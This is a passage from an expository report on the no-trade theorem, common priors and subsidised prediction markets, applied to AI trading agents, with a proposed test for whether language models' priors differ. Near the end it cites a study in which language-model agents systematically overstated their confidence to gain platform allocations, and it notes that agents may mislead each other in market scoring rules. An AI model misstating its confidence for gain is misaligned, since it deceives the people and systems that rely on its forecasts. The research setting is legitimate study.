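
Milgrom and Stokey report that the economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would accept him.

### Different priors lead to one round of trade

The theorem does not require a common prior over outcomes. Concordance means only that traders interpret the evidence in the same way, which Morris calls an "agreed interpretation of signals" in *Trade and Information*. Two agents may disagree about how often ships are late and still agree about what a port scan shows. They will bet on their disagreement before any news arrives, which makes their position efficient by their own beliefs. News they interpret in the same way then gives them no reason to trade again.

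Suppose the two models that put the chance of lateness at 0.6 and 0.4, A and B respectively, each have $100 and utility equal to the logarithm of their money. Before any news, their best even-money bet is for $20. A will then have $120 if the ship is late and $80 if it is on time, and B the reverse. For both, a larger bet would add more risk than the extra expected winnings are worth.

Now a port scan arrives, and both models consider its result four times as likely if the ship is late as if it is on time. A's probability of lateness rises to 0.86 and B's to 0.73. They still disagree, but no further bet would benefit both. A now puts the odds of lateness at 6 to 1, but it will have $120 if the ship is late and $80 if it is on time, so an extra dollar matters to it only two thirds as much if the ship is late. A would therefore give up at most 6 × 80/120 = 4 dollars payable if the ship is on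 time for one payable if it is late. B puts the odds at 8 to 3, and its limit is also 4 dollars, from 8/3 × 120/80.

If B instead considers the scan uninformative, B's rate of exchange stays at one for one while A's is four for one, so both would accept any rate in between. At the price that balances supply and demand, A gives up about $38 payable if the ship is on time in exchange for about $21 more if it is late. For public news, Milgrom and Stokey show that there will be no further trade exactly when the traders agree on the relative likelihood of the news under each pair of outcomes. They may still disagree about how often such news arrives. So we would expect AI agents that differ only in their priors to trade once and then stop. If they trade again after every report, one explanation is that they interpret the reports differently.

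When both models accept the scan as evidence, the price of a dollar payable if the ship is late rises from 50 to 80 cents. The implied odds go from even to 4 to 1, and this factor of four is the strength of the evidence. An outsider could calculate it from the price change without knowing either model's prior, wealth or attitude to risk. Milgrom and Stokey prove that when the traders' signals are private, there is always an equilibrium in which the change in relative prices reveals everything the signals jointly show about the outcome. In any equilibrium with strictly risk-averse traders, an agent that has seen the price change loses nothing by ignoring its own signal. They admit that if nobody can profit from information, it is unclear why anyone gathers it or how it gets into prices.

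### Buying in order to resell

An agent might buy an asset for more than it is worth in the hope of reselling it for even more. Tirole considers an asset that pays $1 each period, and traders who value a dollar next period at 50 cents today. All its future payments are worth $1 today. Yet prices of $2, $3, $5 and $9 in successive periods look fair at every step. For example, someone who pays $2 today gets the $1 payment next period and can resell the asset for $3, and that $4 is worth $2 today.

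These prices cause trouble when two traders sell the asset back and forth. The original owner can secure $2 by selling and leaving the market, and the other trader can break even by leaving after its first resale. Together they would get $2 from an asset that pays only $1, so they cannot both carry out their plans. Tirole proves that such price bubbles cannot arise among finitely many risk-neutral traders with a common prior if each plans over the whole future. They can arise if new traders keep coming, or if traders look only one period ahead. An AI agent that evaluates each purchase by next period's price could therefore join a bubble that an agent that plans further ahead would avoid.

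### Trade that serves a need

People trade a lot in real markets, so some of the theorem's conditions must often fail there. The starting point may be inefficient. If the two companies have not yet insured each other when the tracking data arrive, their agents may still trade. An observer who knows that both have private data might mistake this insurance for speculation. The agents would do better to sign early, because if a public notice first reveals that the ship is late, B's company has $100 for certain and no reason to share it.

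Sometimes the contract that agents need does not exist. If nobody offers a contract on lateness, agents may bet on the port's report instead, because the report partly stands in for lateness. Milgrom and Stokey note that risk-averse traders can then find such side bets attractive, though they would otherwise avoid them.

An agent that is hedging will even accept a bet on which it expects to lose money. Without insurance, A's company has $36 if the ship is late and $100 if it is on time. Its agent should accept a contract that pays $30 if the ship is late and costs $34 if it is on time. The expected loss is $2, but the contract leaves the company with $66 either way, which has a utility of 8.12, compared with 8 without the contract. Another agent can profit from taking the other side, so the trade can be rational for both.

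Other traders have to buy or sell regardless of the price. In one of Tirole's examples, rational traders together want *k* contracts for each dollar that the price is below a contract's expected value. If others must sell *x* contracts, the price settles *x*/*k* dollars below the expected value, so the rational traders expect to gain *x*²/*k* dollars in total. With *k* = 100, an AI agent instructed to sell ten contracts by Friday would lower the price by 10 cents, for a total expected loss of $1.

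Such sellers also make it possible for informed agents to trade with each other. Suppose agent 2 can buy the contract at 40 cents but cannot tell whether the seller is agent 1 or an agent whose owner needs cash and will sell in any state. Agent 2 would gain a total of 40 cents across the four states it considers possible if the seller needs cash, because that seller does not refuse in state 4. It would lose a total of 20 cents across those states if the seller is agent 1. Agent 2 should therefore buy if the chance that the seller needs cash is more than one third. Agent 1 can then also sell at a profit, and the owner who needs cash bears the cost on average.

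The same threshold applies if the other kind of seller is merely naive, since an agent that ignores what a purchase reveals also sells in state 4. This is a failure of common knowledge, and a fully rational party can still bet. Tirole writes that a trader may profit from participating if "able to find a 'sucker'".

Tirole also mentions traders who like risk. An AI agent can behave like one even if it doesn't value risk itself. For example, if an agent is behind in a trading contest and succeeds only by finishing first, it should accept fair bets and even some unfair ones.

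### Markets with a subsidy

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, starts from the "irrational participation problem". By the no-trade theorem, rational agents have no reason to join a market once they have hedged their risks. A second problem arises when one agent has information and all the others know they have none, because nobody will take the other side of the trade. Hanson's solution to both is the market scoring rule, a kind of subsidised market.

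The market always displays a probability for each outcome, and any agent may replace these probabilities with its own. In the logarithmic version, once the outcome is known, the agent receives

*b* × ln(new probability / old probability),

where both probabilities are those of the outcome that occurred, and *b* is an amount of money that the operator chooses. If the result is negative, the agent pays. Hanson has each agent deposit the most it could lose. An agent that leaves the probabilities alone receives nothing. An agent that disagrees with them expects a profit if it reports its own, because the expected logarithm of a reported probability is highest when the report is honest.

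Suppose agents 1 and 2 from the nine-state example trade in such a market. The operator sets *b* at $100 and opens the market at the event's prior probability of two ninths. If the agents report honestly at every turn, they give the same numbers as in their conversation.

| Who trades | Change in probability | Expected profit | If the event has occurred | If it has not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2/9 to 1/3 | $3.24 | +$40.55 | −$15.42 |
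| Agent 2 | 1/3 to 1/2 | $5.89 | +$40.55 | −$28.77 |
| Agent 1 | 1/2 to 1/3 | $5.66 | −$40.55 | +$28.77 |
| Both, in total | 2/9 to 1/3 | | +$40.55 | −$15.42 |

Each agent expects to profit from every trade when it makes it. Trading stops when the agents agree on a probability of one third. The intermediate payments cancel out, so the operator's cost depends only on the opening and final probabilities, however many agents trade. In state 1 the event has not occurred, so the two agents together pay the operator $15.42. If they report honestly in every state, they together gain an average of $31.75 over the nine states, and the operator loses the same amount. The operator can lose at most $150.41, which it would pay if the event had occurred and the final probability were 1.

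This is consistent with the no-trade theorem because the operator, which is a party to every trade, accepts an expected loss to get the forecast. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to trade, just as agent 2 withdrew from the contract at 40 cents. The subsidy also gives agents a reason to gather information. An AI agent in such a market should trade whenever its probability, after accounting for what earlier trades reveal, differs from the displayed one. It should look for more evidence as long as the expected profit exceeds the cost.

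It may not report honestly at every turn, though. Agent 1 knows that agent 2 will move the probability to one half, and an agent that expects a second turn may gain by misleading the other in its first. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) acknowledges that agents may be tempted to lie along the way, but argues that repeated payments should still lead them to the point where each can predict what the others will report.

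### Agents that misread their evidence

The proofs also assume that agents draw every available conclusion from what they observe, including from silence. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, written in 1989, Geanakoplos (2021) asks which failures to do so lead to bets. He takes his theme from the Sherlock Holmes story in which the important clue is that a dog did not bark. Holmes draws a conclusion from the silence, but Watson, like most people, might not notice it.

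In one of Geanakoplos's examples, agent 1 loses money to an agent with less information. In a shipping version of the example, a ship is on course with probability 3/7, or has strayed north or south with probability 2/7 each. A northern and a southern station each send an "all clear" unless the ship has strayed their way. If the ship has strayed north, only the southern message arrives. Agent 1 correctly rules out south but does not notice that the northern message is missing. It therefore thinks the ship is on course with probability 3/5, when it should be certain that the ship is off course. It makes the same mistake in reverse if the ship has strayed south. If the ship is on course, both messages arrive and agent 1 is certain that it is on course.

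Agent 1 will therefore always bet at even money that the ship is on course. It wins only three times in seven, an average loss of about 14 cents per dollar. Agent 2, which receives no messages, profits by accepting every bet.

Yet an agent can fail to learn from silence without letting others profit from its mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a ship has strayed, and a single station sends an alarm if it has. Agent 1 understands the alarm, but still believes the chance is 50% when none arrives. Someone proposes a bet in which agent 1 wins $1 from agent 2 if the ship has strayed and loses 50 cents to it if not. Agent 1 would always accept, but it would earn an average of 25 cents per bet, so agent 2 refuses. If agent 1 stood to lose $2 instead, it would accept only after an alarm, when agent 2 would be sure to lose, so agent 2 would again refuse.

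Geanakoplos proves that agents who start from an efficient position will not speculate in equilibrium, even if they make errors, as long as they meet three requirements. First, no agent may rule out the true state. Second, whatever an agent knows, it must also know in every other state that it considers possible. Third, if an agent could end up with either of two sets of possible states, the sets must not overlap unless one contains the other. This holds when an agent takes in reports in a fixed order but sometimes stops early. The agent with two stations breaks the third requirement, since it overlooks the north in one case and the south in the other. For any agent that breaks one of these requirements, there is some bet that it or others will make. Geanakoplos points out that such agents behave as if their priors differed, even if they started with the same prior.

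A language-model agent could make the same mistake as the agent with two stations if it takes the documents it retrieves at face value and never considers why an expected one is missing. It would then bet too readily and could lose money to agents with less information.

An agent may also fail to consider a possibility at all. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, distinguish failing to attend to something, lacking the concepts to think of it, and being unable to process it. They show that speculative trade is consistent with unawareness. Suppose a strike has closed a canal on the ship's route, and A has not considered that the ship needs the canal. When B offers to bet on lateness, A considers every reason it can think of for B's offer, finds none that should worry it, and accepts. If A has merely overlooked the canal, a question about it may make A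 reconsider. A question would not help if A's training data ended before the canal opened and A cannot look it up, or if A has the full shipping schedule but cannot work through it in time.

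## What a bet reveals about the priors of those who make it

By the no-trade theorem, agents with a common prior do not knowingly make purely speculative bets. The converse also holds when there are finitely many states. If no common prior could have produced the agents' posteriors, then there is a bet that every agent expects to gain from in every state. A bet between agents can therefore indicate that their priors differ, provided that nothing else explains the bet.

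In the simplest case, two models have the same shipping records but put the chance of a late delivery at 0.6 and 0.4. A contract that pays $1 if the delivery is late is worth 60 cents to the first model and 40 cents to the second, so the first will buy from the second at any price in between. At 50 cents, each expects to gain 10 cents per contract. Because neither has private information, their disagreement can be common knowledge.

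### The proof by separation

Morris proved the converse in his 1991 thesis. He thought it so straightforward that he attached little importance to it, and he published it in 1994 as one part of a lemma in an appendix. Yossi Feinberg later found it independently. Samet (1998) then gave a short geometric proof in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*.

Samet starts with an agent's posteriors and works back to the priors that could have led to them. If A's partition has two cells, A has one posterior for each. Any weighted average of the two is a possible prior, because the weights are the cells' prior probabilities, which the posteriors don't determine. These averages form a line segment when there are two cells and a triangle when there are three. Such sets are convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. A common prior is one that belongs to both agents'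 sets.

1. If there is no common prior, the two sets do not overlap.
2. A flat surface can then separate them, as a straight line can separate two discs on a page. In terms of probabilities, there is an amount of money for each state, and a threshold *c*, such that the expected amount is above *c* under all of A's possible priors and below *c* under all of B's.
3. Let A pay *c* and receive the amount for the true state, with B on the other side. Each agent expects to gain under all of its possible priors.
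4. An agent's posteriors are themselves among its possible priors, since all the weight may be on one cell. So each agent expects to gain whatever it has learned, and this is common knowledge.

With 0.6 and 0.4, each agent has only one cell, so each set is a single point. The amounts are the contract's payoffs, and *c* is its price.

The theorem can also reveal bets that are hard to spot. In an example adapted from *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024), A knows whether a port is congested and B knows whether the canal leading to it is busy. A considers the two unrelated and always gives the canal an even chance of being busy. B gives the port an even chance of being congested if the canal is quiet, but is certain that the port is clear if the canal is busy.

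No common prior fits these posteriors. It would have to give zero probability to a congested port with a busy canal, because B rules that out. A considers a quiet canal just as likely when the port is congested, so a congested port with a quiet canal would also need probability zero. By the same reasoning, so would the remaining two states. Yet both agents would want this bet:

| Port | Canal | A receives | B receives |
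|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Quiet | +$2 | −$2 |
| Clear | Busy | −$1 | +$1 |
| Congested | Quiet | −$3 | +$3 |
| Congested | Busy | +$4 | −$4 |

A expects to gain 50 cents whether the port is clear or congested. B expects to gain 50 cents if the canal is quiet and $1 if it is busy. A broker could charge each agent 50 cents to arrange the bet and make $1 whatever happened, and neither agent would expect a loss. Hellman and Pintér prove that when the agents have no common prior, an outsider with any probabilities can expect to profit from offers on which the agents never expect to lose.

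A real market may not offer such a contract. Morris shows that if agents can bet only on the outcome, and not on each other's evidence, the absence of a bet they would all accept implies something weaker than a common prior.

### Bets that only some agents want, or only sometimes

An observer usually sees agents bet in only one of the possible states. Hellman and Pintér therefore match weaker kinds of trade with stronger kinds of common prior.

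Suppose A and B always know which ocean a ship is in, and they agree about ships in the Atlantic. If the ship is in the Pacific, A thinks it is equally likely to be late or on time, while B is certain it will be late. A prior that puts all its weight on the Atlantic is consistent with both agents' posteriors, so a common prior technically exists, and no bet appeals to both agents in every state. But when the ship is in the Pacific, both would like a bet in which A pays B $1 if it is late and B pays A $2 if it is on time. A expects to gain 50 cents and B expects to gain $1.

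The agents have no bet of this kind if and only if their posteriors fit a universal common prior, which is a common prior that gives positive probability to every set of states that can be commonly certain. A set can be commonly certain if, in each of its states, every agent is sure that the true state belongs to the set. Here, the states with the ship in the Pacific form one such set.

In a still weaker kind of trade, nobody ever expects a loss and somebody sometimes expects a gain. If A sometimes learns that a ship has sunk, and B always considers this impossible, B would promise A $1 in that event and ask for nothing in return. Such trades are ruled out only if the agents' posteriors fit a strong common prior, which gives positive probability to every cell of every agent's partition.

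### What prices and stakes show

Someone who sees a single trade at 50 cents learns only that the price lies between the two agents' probabilities, even if both are risk-neutral and uninformed. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would lead to the same trade as 0.9 and 0.1. The observer can learn more by raising the price until the buyer stops buying and lowering it until the seller stops selling.

The expected gains also limit how close the priors can be. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* defines a "prior distance" that is zero when there is a common prior. For two agents, it is half the sum of the state-by-state differences between the closest pair of possible priors. For 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is 0.2 whether the delivery is late or punctual, so the distance is 0.2. If the distance is δ, no bet with payments of at most $1 can give both agents an expected gain of more than δ dollars in every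 state. Our two models reach this limit, since each expects to gain 20 cents from a one-dollar bet at even money. With a distance of one billionth, two agents could not both expect more than a cent from any bet with payments of up to $10 million.

A stake can reveal an exact probability if the observer knows how the agent chooses it. Take an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth *W*, and gives the event a probability of *q*. If it spends a share *x* of its wealth on contracts at price *p*, it will have *W*(1 − *x* + *x*/*p*) if the event happens and *W*(1 − *x*) if it does not. It therefore chooses *x* to maximise

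*q* ln(1 − *x* + *x*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *x*).

The solution, a known result that *Condorcet Markets* (2023) restates, is *x* = (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) when *q* is above *p*. At a price of 50 cents, the model that assigns the event a probability of 0.6 should thus spend 0.1/0.5, or 20%, of its wealth. An agent that bets against the event should spend a share of (*p* − *q*)/*p*, which is also 20% for the model with a probability of 0.4. An observer can reverse the first formula to infer that a buyer that spends a share *x* of its wealth at price *p* assigns the event a probability of *p* + *x*(1 − *p*).

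When such agents have equal wealth and trade with each other, the market price is the average of their probabilities, here 50 cents. With unequal wealth, the average gives more weight to the richer agents. If the model at 0.6 had three times as much money as the model at 0.4, the price would be 55 cents. With their probabilities unchanged, the richer model would then stake about 11% of its wealth and the poorer one about 27%.

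Many bettors stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly formula recommends. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that an agent that stakes half the recommended amount bets like one that stakes the full amount but has half the wealth. A stake of 20% of wealth at 50 cents could therefore come from an agent that stakes the full amount and has a probability of 0.6, or from one that stakes half and has a probability of 0.7. Their stakes differ at other prices. At 55 cents, the first stakes 11% and the second 17%. Each stops buying when the price reaches its probability, at 60 cents for the first and 70 for the second, so the stopping price is a better guide to an agent's probability than the stake. A risk-neutral agent would stake everything it had at any favourable price, so its stake shows only which side it favours.

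Stakes in experiments do not seem to follow the formula. In Todasco's betting game, each model started with a million coins and never lost money over a round. At even odds, a stake of 1,000 coins or less would imply a probability barely above 50%, but bets of that size were right 74% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the models placed 150 bets per round, with a limit on each bet and on the total. One model began a run by staking a single coin on every question. An observer could use the stakes in this game to tell which predictions the models were more confident about, but not to infer their probabilities.

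### Other explanations for the same bet

Private information that the agents have not yet inferred from each other's offers can look like a difference in priors. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (Lipman, 2003) begins with two agents who openly disagree about whether an asset is worth $1 or $2. The owner puts the chance of $1 at two thirds, and the other agent puts it at one third. The owner therefore values the asset at $1.33 and the other agent values it at $1.67, so a sale at $1.50 appeals to both.

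Lipman extends the port-report table so that the agents have a common prior and get the same two valuations from different evidence. Both know that the sale appeals to both, both know that they know it, and so on up to any chosen number of levels. Each extra level doubles the number of states, so ten levels require 2,048 states. The method works for any finite example, unless one agent rules out something that another considers possible. An observer who does not control the agents' evidence cannot be certain that their priors differ, however often the agents confirm that they still want a bet.

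Hedging can mislead an observer who doesn't know the agents' other interests. The two companies that insured each other against a late or punctual delivery both put the chance of lateness at one half. An observer who overlooked their businesses, and assumed that each had $100 and maximised its expected log wealth, would think each had staked 32% of its wealth on their $32 bet. The observer would then infer that one company put the chance of lateness at 0.66 and the other at 0.34.

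An agent may also value money more in one outcome than in the other. Suppose A puts the chance that the ship is late at 0.5, and a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to A's owner if it is late. A weighs each outcome by its probability times the value of a dollar in that outcome. This gives 0.75 for late and 0.5 for on time, the same ratio as 0.6 to 0.4. A will therefore accept exactly the same bets as an agent that puts the chance at 0.6 and values a dollar equally in both outcomes, so no series of bets can tell them apart. Yamin and colleagues deal with a more general form of this problem by assuming that an agent's preferences depend only on its action and the outcome. If preferences could also depend on the evidence, they alone could explain any behaviour.

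A bet can also change how the agents behave. In an example from *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty* (Guarino and Tsakas, 2021), Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to make either of his two moves. Depending on Bob's move, a bet on the game pays her 20 or −10 if she makes her first move, and −10 or 10 if she makes her second. Her expected payment is 5 for the first move and 0 for the second, so the bet gives her a reason to prefer the first. Guarino and Tsakas avoid this by considering only bets whose expected payment to an agent does not depend on what that agent does. For the same reason, nobody should offer a bet on late delivery to a purchasing agent that can delay the customs paperwork.

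Errors alone may produce trades. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for forecasts on 100 combinations of stock and day. In 48 of them, its prices allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1% of the stake, and in 6 the profit was at least 1%. Rounding could not account for this. If one model's prices conflict with each other by that much, a similar gap between two models' prices is weak evidence that their priors differ.

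Agents may also have something to gain besides the bet itself, such as a market operator's subsidy. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that language-model agents systematically overstated their confidence when this affected what a platform allocated to them. They overstated it much less under payment rules designed to reward honesty, once they had help calculating their payoffs.

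Researchers who design markets for language models also have to allow for several causes of a bet at once. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) models agents that have private signals, may have different priors, and choose their forecasts and wagers separately.

### A test with repeated offers

The following test for AI agents is new to this report. It is meant to rule out other explanations for a bet before anyone attributes the bet to different priors.

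1. Choose an event that neither agent can influence and that does not otherwise matter to their owners.
2. Give both agents the same documents and the same amount of play money. Tell each that the other has them too. Remove subsidies and any reward for trading.
3. Ask many fresh instances of each agent for a probability, and ask others for the highest price at which they would buy and the lowest at which they would sell.
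4. If the prices leave room for a trade, offer a contract at a price in between, with a one-cent fee for each side. Let the agents decide without seeing each other's answers.
5. Tell each agent what the other decided and offer the contract again. Repeat this for several rounds.

Step 3 uses separate conversations so that stating a probability doesn't influence the choice that follows. Yamin and colleagues took the same precaution. Repetition helps to distinguish differences between models from differences between runs. Smolin and Wilder let models begin reasoning, split the conversation into branches, and compared beliefs across the branches. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully during deliberation, so an instance that has been thinking for a while may no longer have the same probabilities as the model it came from.

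Agents that differ only in their priors should keep trading in step 5, because they learn nothing about the event from the other side's willingness to trade. Agents that first traded because of private information should stop once they have taken each other's decisions into account.

This reasoning works only if the agents can learn from decisions, so the experimenter should test that separately. One way is to give both agents the port-report table as their prior, show each agent its own part of report 3, and offer the even-money bet of $1 with the same fee. An agent that thinks ahead should refuse at once. An agent that learns only from the decisions it hears about should accept twice and then refuse. The first pair of acceptances rules out reports 1 and 5, and the second leaves only report 3. If the agents still accept the third offer, their continued betting in the main test is weak evidence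 about their priors.

A second control should repeat the offer without revealing the other agent's decision. A language model might change its answer just because it is asked twice, and the experimenter could mistake the change for an inference from the other agent's decision.

Training data are harder to equalise than documents. If A's training data included years of records for the same shipping route and B's did not, A would still have private information. Using an invented company and route would reduce this problem, though the models' general knowledge of shipping could still differ. The models might also weigh the same document differently, but this is a difference in priors, since a prior includes how likely each document is under each outcome.

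### Why refusing to bet does not prove a common prior

Agents with different priors may have no reason to bet once they receive their evidence. Hellman and Pintér give an example with five states. Agent 1 can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}, and agent 2 only whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. Agent 2 starts with a probability of 1/5 for each state. Agent 1 starts with 1/6 for each of states 1, 2 and 3, and 1/4 for each of states 4 and 5.

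Before learning anything, the two agents would bet on {4, 5} at 45 cents, because agent 1 gives it a probability of 1/2 and agent 2 gives it 2/5. After learning its cell, agent 1 has the same posterior as if it had started with 1/5 for every state. A common prior therefore fits both agents' posteriors, even though they started with different priors. They originally disagreed about which evidence agent 1 would receive, and that disagreement doesn't affect agent 1's posteriors. An experimenter who wants to compare starting priors should therefore offer bets before handing out private information. Hellman shows that further information never increases the prior distance.

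With some information partitions, agents' posteriors always fit a common prior, even if their actual priors differ. Hellman and Samet, in *How Common Are Common Priors?*, consider partitions for which nothing narrower than the whole set of states is common knowledge. If splitting any one cell would make something narrower common knowledge, every possible combination of posteriors fits a common prior. This is the case when one agent knows the exact state and the other knows nothing. If some cell could be split without making anything narrower common knowledge, posteriors that fit a common prior are rare.

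Agents may also refuse to bet because they do not commit to a single prior. In *Sharing Beliefs*, Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues (1999) observe that in the standard model every disagreement about probabilities leads to a bet, yet people bet much less than this implies. They consider agents that have a set of priors and judge each option by its worst expected utility over the set. If A's probabilities for lateness run from 0.45 to 0.65 and B's from 0.35 to 0.55, A will buy the one-dollar contract only below 45 cents, and B will sell it only above 55 cents. B will buy only below 35 cents, and A will sell only above 65 cents. No price suits both, although their sets of priors differ. If A's range were 0.55 to 0.65 and B's were 0.35 to 0.45, they could trade at 50 cents, and each would expect to gain at least 5 cents.

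Billot and colleagues prove that risk-averse agents of this kind, starting from full insurance, have no mutually beneficial bet if and only if their sets of priors have at least one prior in common. They describe a "grey area" in which agents neither agree nor disagree enough to bet. The same result holds for agents that follow the economist Truman Bewley's rule of leaving a riskless position only if the alternative is better under every prior in their set.

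When three agents each hold a set of priors and there are at least three possible outcomes, every two of the sets may share a prior even though no prior belongs to all three. No two of the agents would then bet with each other, but all three would accept some bet together, so testing them only in pairs would miss it.

When agents have private information, whether they bet can depend on how they update their sets of priors. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Multiple Priors*, show that if agents start with the same set and update every prior in it, no bet will give all of them an expected gain in every state. But if each agent keeps only the priors that made its own evidence most likely, they may bet.

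Even agents with identical sets of priors may trade if they already hold risky positions. Suppose A and B both put the probability of lateness between 0.4 and 0.6, and an old even-money bet commits them to exchange $1 depending on the outcome. Each has a worst-case expected loss of 20 cents, so both would like to cancel the bet. Cancelling it is a trade that reduces the uncertainty they face, and is not evidence that their priors differ.

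### When one agent could know the answer

What an agent might know can rule out certain trades, regardless of the agents' priors. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) defines a trade as a situation in which the agents' expected values for a contract are common knowledge but differ. If everyone knows that one agent always knows what the contract is worth, no such trade is possible, because the others would adopt that agent's valuation.

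A much weaker condition is enough to rule out trade. Galanis calls a contract threshold verifiable if, among the states that common knowledge leaves open, some agent knows in one that the contract's value is below a certain number and knows in another that it is above that number. Whatever the agent's prior, its expected value for the contract must differ between the two states. This expected value therefore cannot be common knowledge, so there is no trade in Galanis's sense. The agent need not know which side of the number the value is on in the actual state. A geologist whose tests might reveal that an oil well is dry, or that it is worth more than a certain amount, could prevent commonly known trade even if the tests are inconclusive. Galanis also proves that some priors do lead to trade if a contract is not threshold verifiable and pays a different amount in every state.

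Two agents may bet with each other even when their combined evidence settles the question. In the connector problem, A knows what was ordered and B knows what was delivered. A may put the chance of a match at one third whatever the order was, and B may put it at two thirds whatever the delivery was. If these probabilities are common knowledge, B can pay A 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the order and delivery match.

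Now suppose the customer may also have cancelled the order, in which case the contract pays $5 and A knows it. This makes the contract threshold verifiable, so at first there is no commonly known trade. But once A announces an expected value of 33 cents, B can tell that the customer has not cancelled. B's expected value is then 67 cents, and both figures are common knowledge. In a similar example, Galanis shows that agents can disagree forever after such an announcement.

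The agents could bet even before the announcement if they may choose another contract and a trade requires only that everyone expects to gain, as in Samet's theorem. Suppose that if the order stands, B wins $1 from A when the connectors match and A wins $1 from B when they do not. If the customer has cancelled, B pays A one cent. If B puts the chance of cancellation at 10%, it expects to gain about 30 cents whichever connector it has seen. A expects to gain 33 cents if the order stands and one cent if it does not. An observer who saw these agents decline the original contract would be wrong to conclude that they had a common prior.

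## Whether rational agents can have different priors

Two models with the same shipping records might put the chance of a late delivery at 0.6 and 0.4. They could then keep betting with each other without either learning anything. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether both models could be rational. If at least one must be irrational, a purely speculative bet that both sides knowingly want always means that someone has reasoned badly. Otherwise, such bets may be normal even between well-designed AI agents.

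### The case for a common prior

The game theorist John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that rational people should assign different probabilities only if they have different information. Aumann cited this view, now called the Harsanyi doctrine, when he discussed the common prior in his agreement theorem. He admitted that the theorem might be evidence against the doctrine, because people who respect each other's opinions often continue to disagree. He did not think this was conclusive, since each may suspect the other of weighing evidence with bias.

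In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) defended the doctrine by contrasting probabilities with tastes. It makes sense to ask an expert how likely a ship is to be late, but not what to want. People also criticise wishful thinking, and this criticism would make little sense if any probability were as good as any other. Aumann suggested adding an axiom to the theory of rational choice: risk-averse agents who have exactly the same information, and whose rationality is common knowledge, never bet against each other except to hedge. But anyone who thinks the two models could both be rational will reject this axiom too.

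Aumann also argued that a theory without common priors predicts very little. In a version of his example, A and B each choose heads, tails or pass. If both pass, B pays A $1. If only one passes, it gets $2 from the other. If neither passes, A wins $9 from B when their choices match and loses $9 when they differ. Passing is the sound choice for both, because it guarantees that A wins at least $1 and that B loses at most $1. But with different priors, A can be two-thirds confident that their choices will match while B is two-thirds confident that they will differ. Each then expects to win $3 from the other, so neither passes.

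Mailath and Samuelson (2019), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, likewise object that allowing different priors imposes "virtually no discipline" on how agents' beliefs relate to each other. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the claim that anything can happen without a common prior. Hellman's limit on the expected gains from a bet, for example, applies even when priors differ. In any case, a theorist's need for sharp predictions gives the model at 0.6 no reason to change its probability. According to Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Morris made a similar point about most defences of the common prior.

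### The case against

The usual rules of rationality apply to one agent at a time. They require an agent's probabilities to add up and require it to update correctly on new evidence, but they don't determine its starting probabilities. The model that puts the chance of a late delivery at 0.6 must put the chance of a punctual one at 0.4, and the model that puts the chance of a late delivery at 0.4 must put the chance of a punctual one at 0.6. Both can do so, and nobody can then guarantee a profit by trading with either model alone.

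Two agents with different priors may end up with nearly the same probabilities after seeing the same evidence. Suppose two models estimate the chance that the next delivery will be late. One starts as if it had seen ten deliveries, six of them late, and the other as if it had seen ten, four of them late. If both then see 1,000 new records with 300 late deliveries, their probabilities will be 306/1,010 and 304/1,010, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 0.2. This convergence requires many relevant records and agreement on how they bear on the next delivery. There are no such records for a one-off event, such as the first voyage through a new canal.

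Harsanyi hoped that principles such as simplicity and indifference could pick out the right prior. The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. For example, it gives "late" a probability of one half if the possibilities are "late" and "not late", but one third if they are "early", "on time" and "late".

Hédoin adds a difficulty for events that depend on what people think. To predict Bob's choice, Ann needs to know what Bob believes, including what he believes about her. Even good principles for choosing priors will help her only if she thinks Bob uses them too. Guarino and Tsakas also consider the common prior well founded for events the agents don't control, but more doubtful for beliefs about each other's choices. Two AI agents may therefore have better grounds for agreeing about a ship than about how each of them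 will bid in an auction.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, argues more directly against the doctrine. If people had common priors, they could not publicly disagree, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that a common prior rules out public disagreement only if it is also common knowledge what that prior is.

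Two agents with the same prior can openly disagree if one of them doesn't know they share it. Suppose B is estimating the chance that a shipment will be late, and is dealing with one of two models without knowing which. One has B's prior and has received a strike alert. The other has a more pessimistic prior and has received no alert. Both would put the chance of lateness at 60%, so B learns nothing when the model announces that figure. By B's own prior, the chance is 60% if there was an alert and 20% if there was not. B considers the two cases equally likely, so it puts the chance at 40%. If the model is the one with B's prior, the two agents disagree even though their priors are the same. AI agents that trade anonymously could easily be in this position.

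### Whether there was ever an earlier stage

The economist Faruk Gul questioned what a common prior means in a 1998 article, reprinted as *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023). If there was an earlier time when the agents had no private information, they had priors then, but nothing guarantees that these were the same. If there was no such time, the model is only a way of writing down what the agents now believe about the world and each other. The "prior" is then part of the notation, and it is unclear what someone who accepts a common prior is accepting.

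Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, answer that present beliefs are enough to give the assumption a meaning. They use an example from Gul in which Agent 1 knows whether it is raining. Agent 2 does not, and puts the chance of rain at either 0.4 or 0.5. Agent 1 considers these two estimates equally likely, whether or not it is raining. The last column shows a contract they construct, with payments multiplied by 100.

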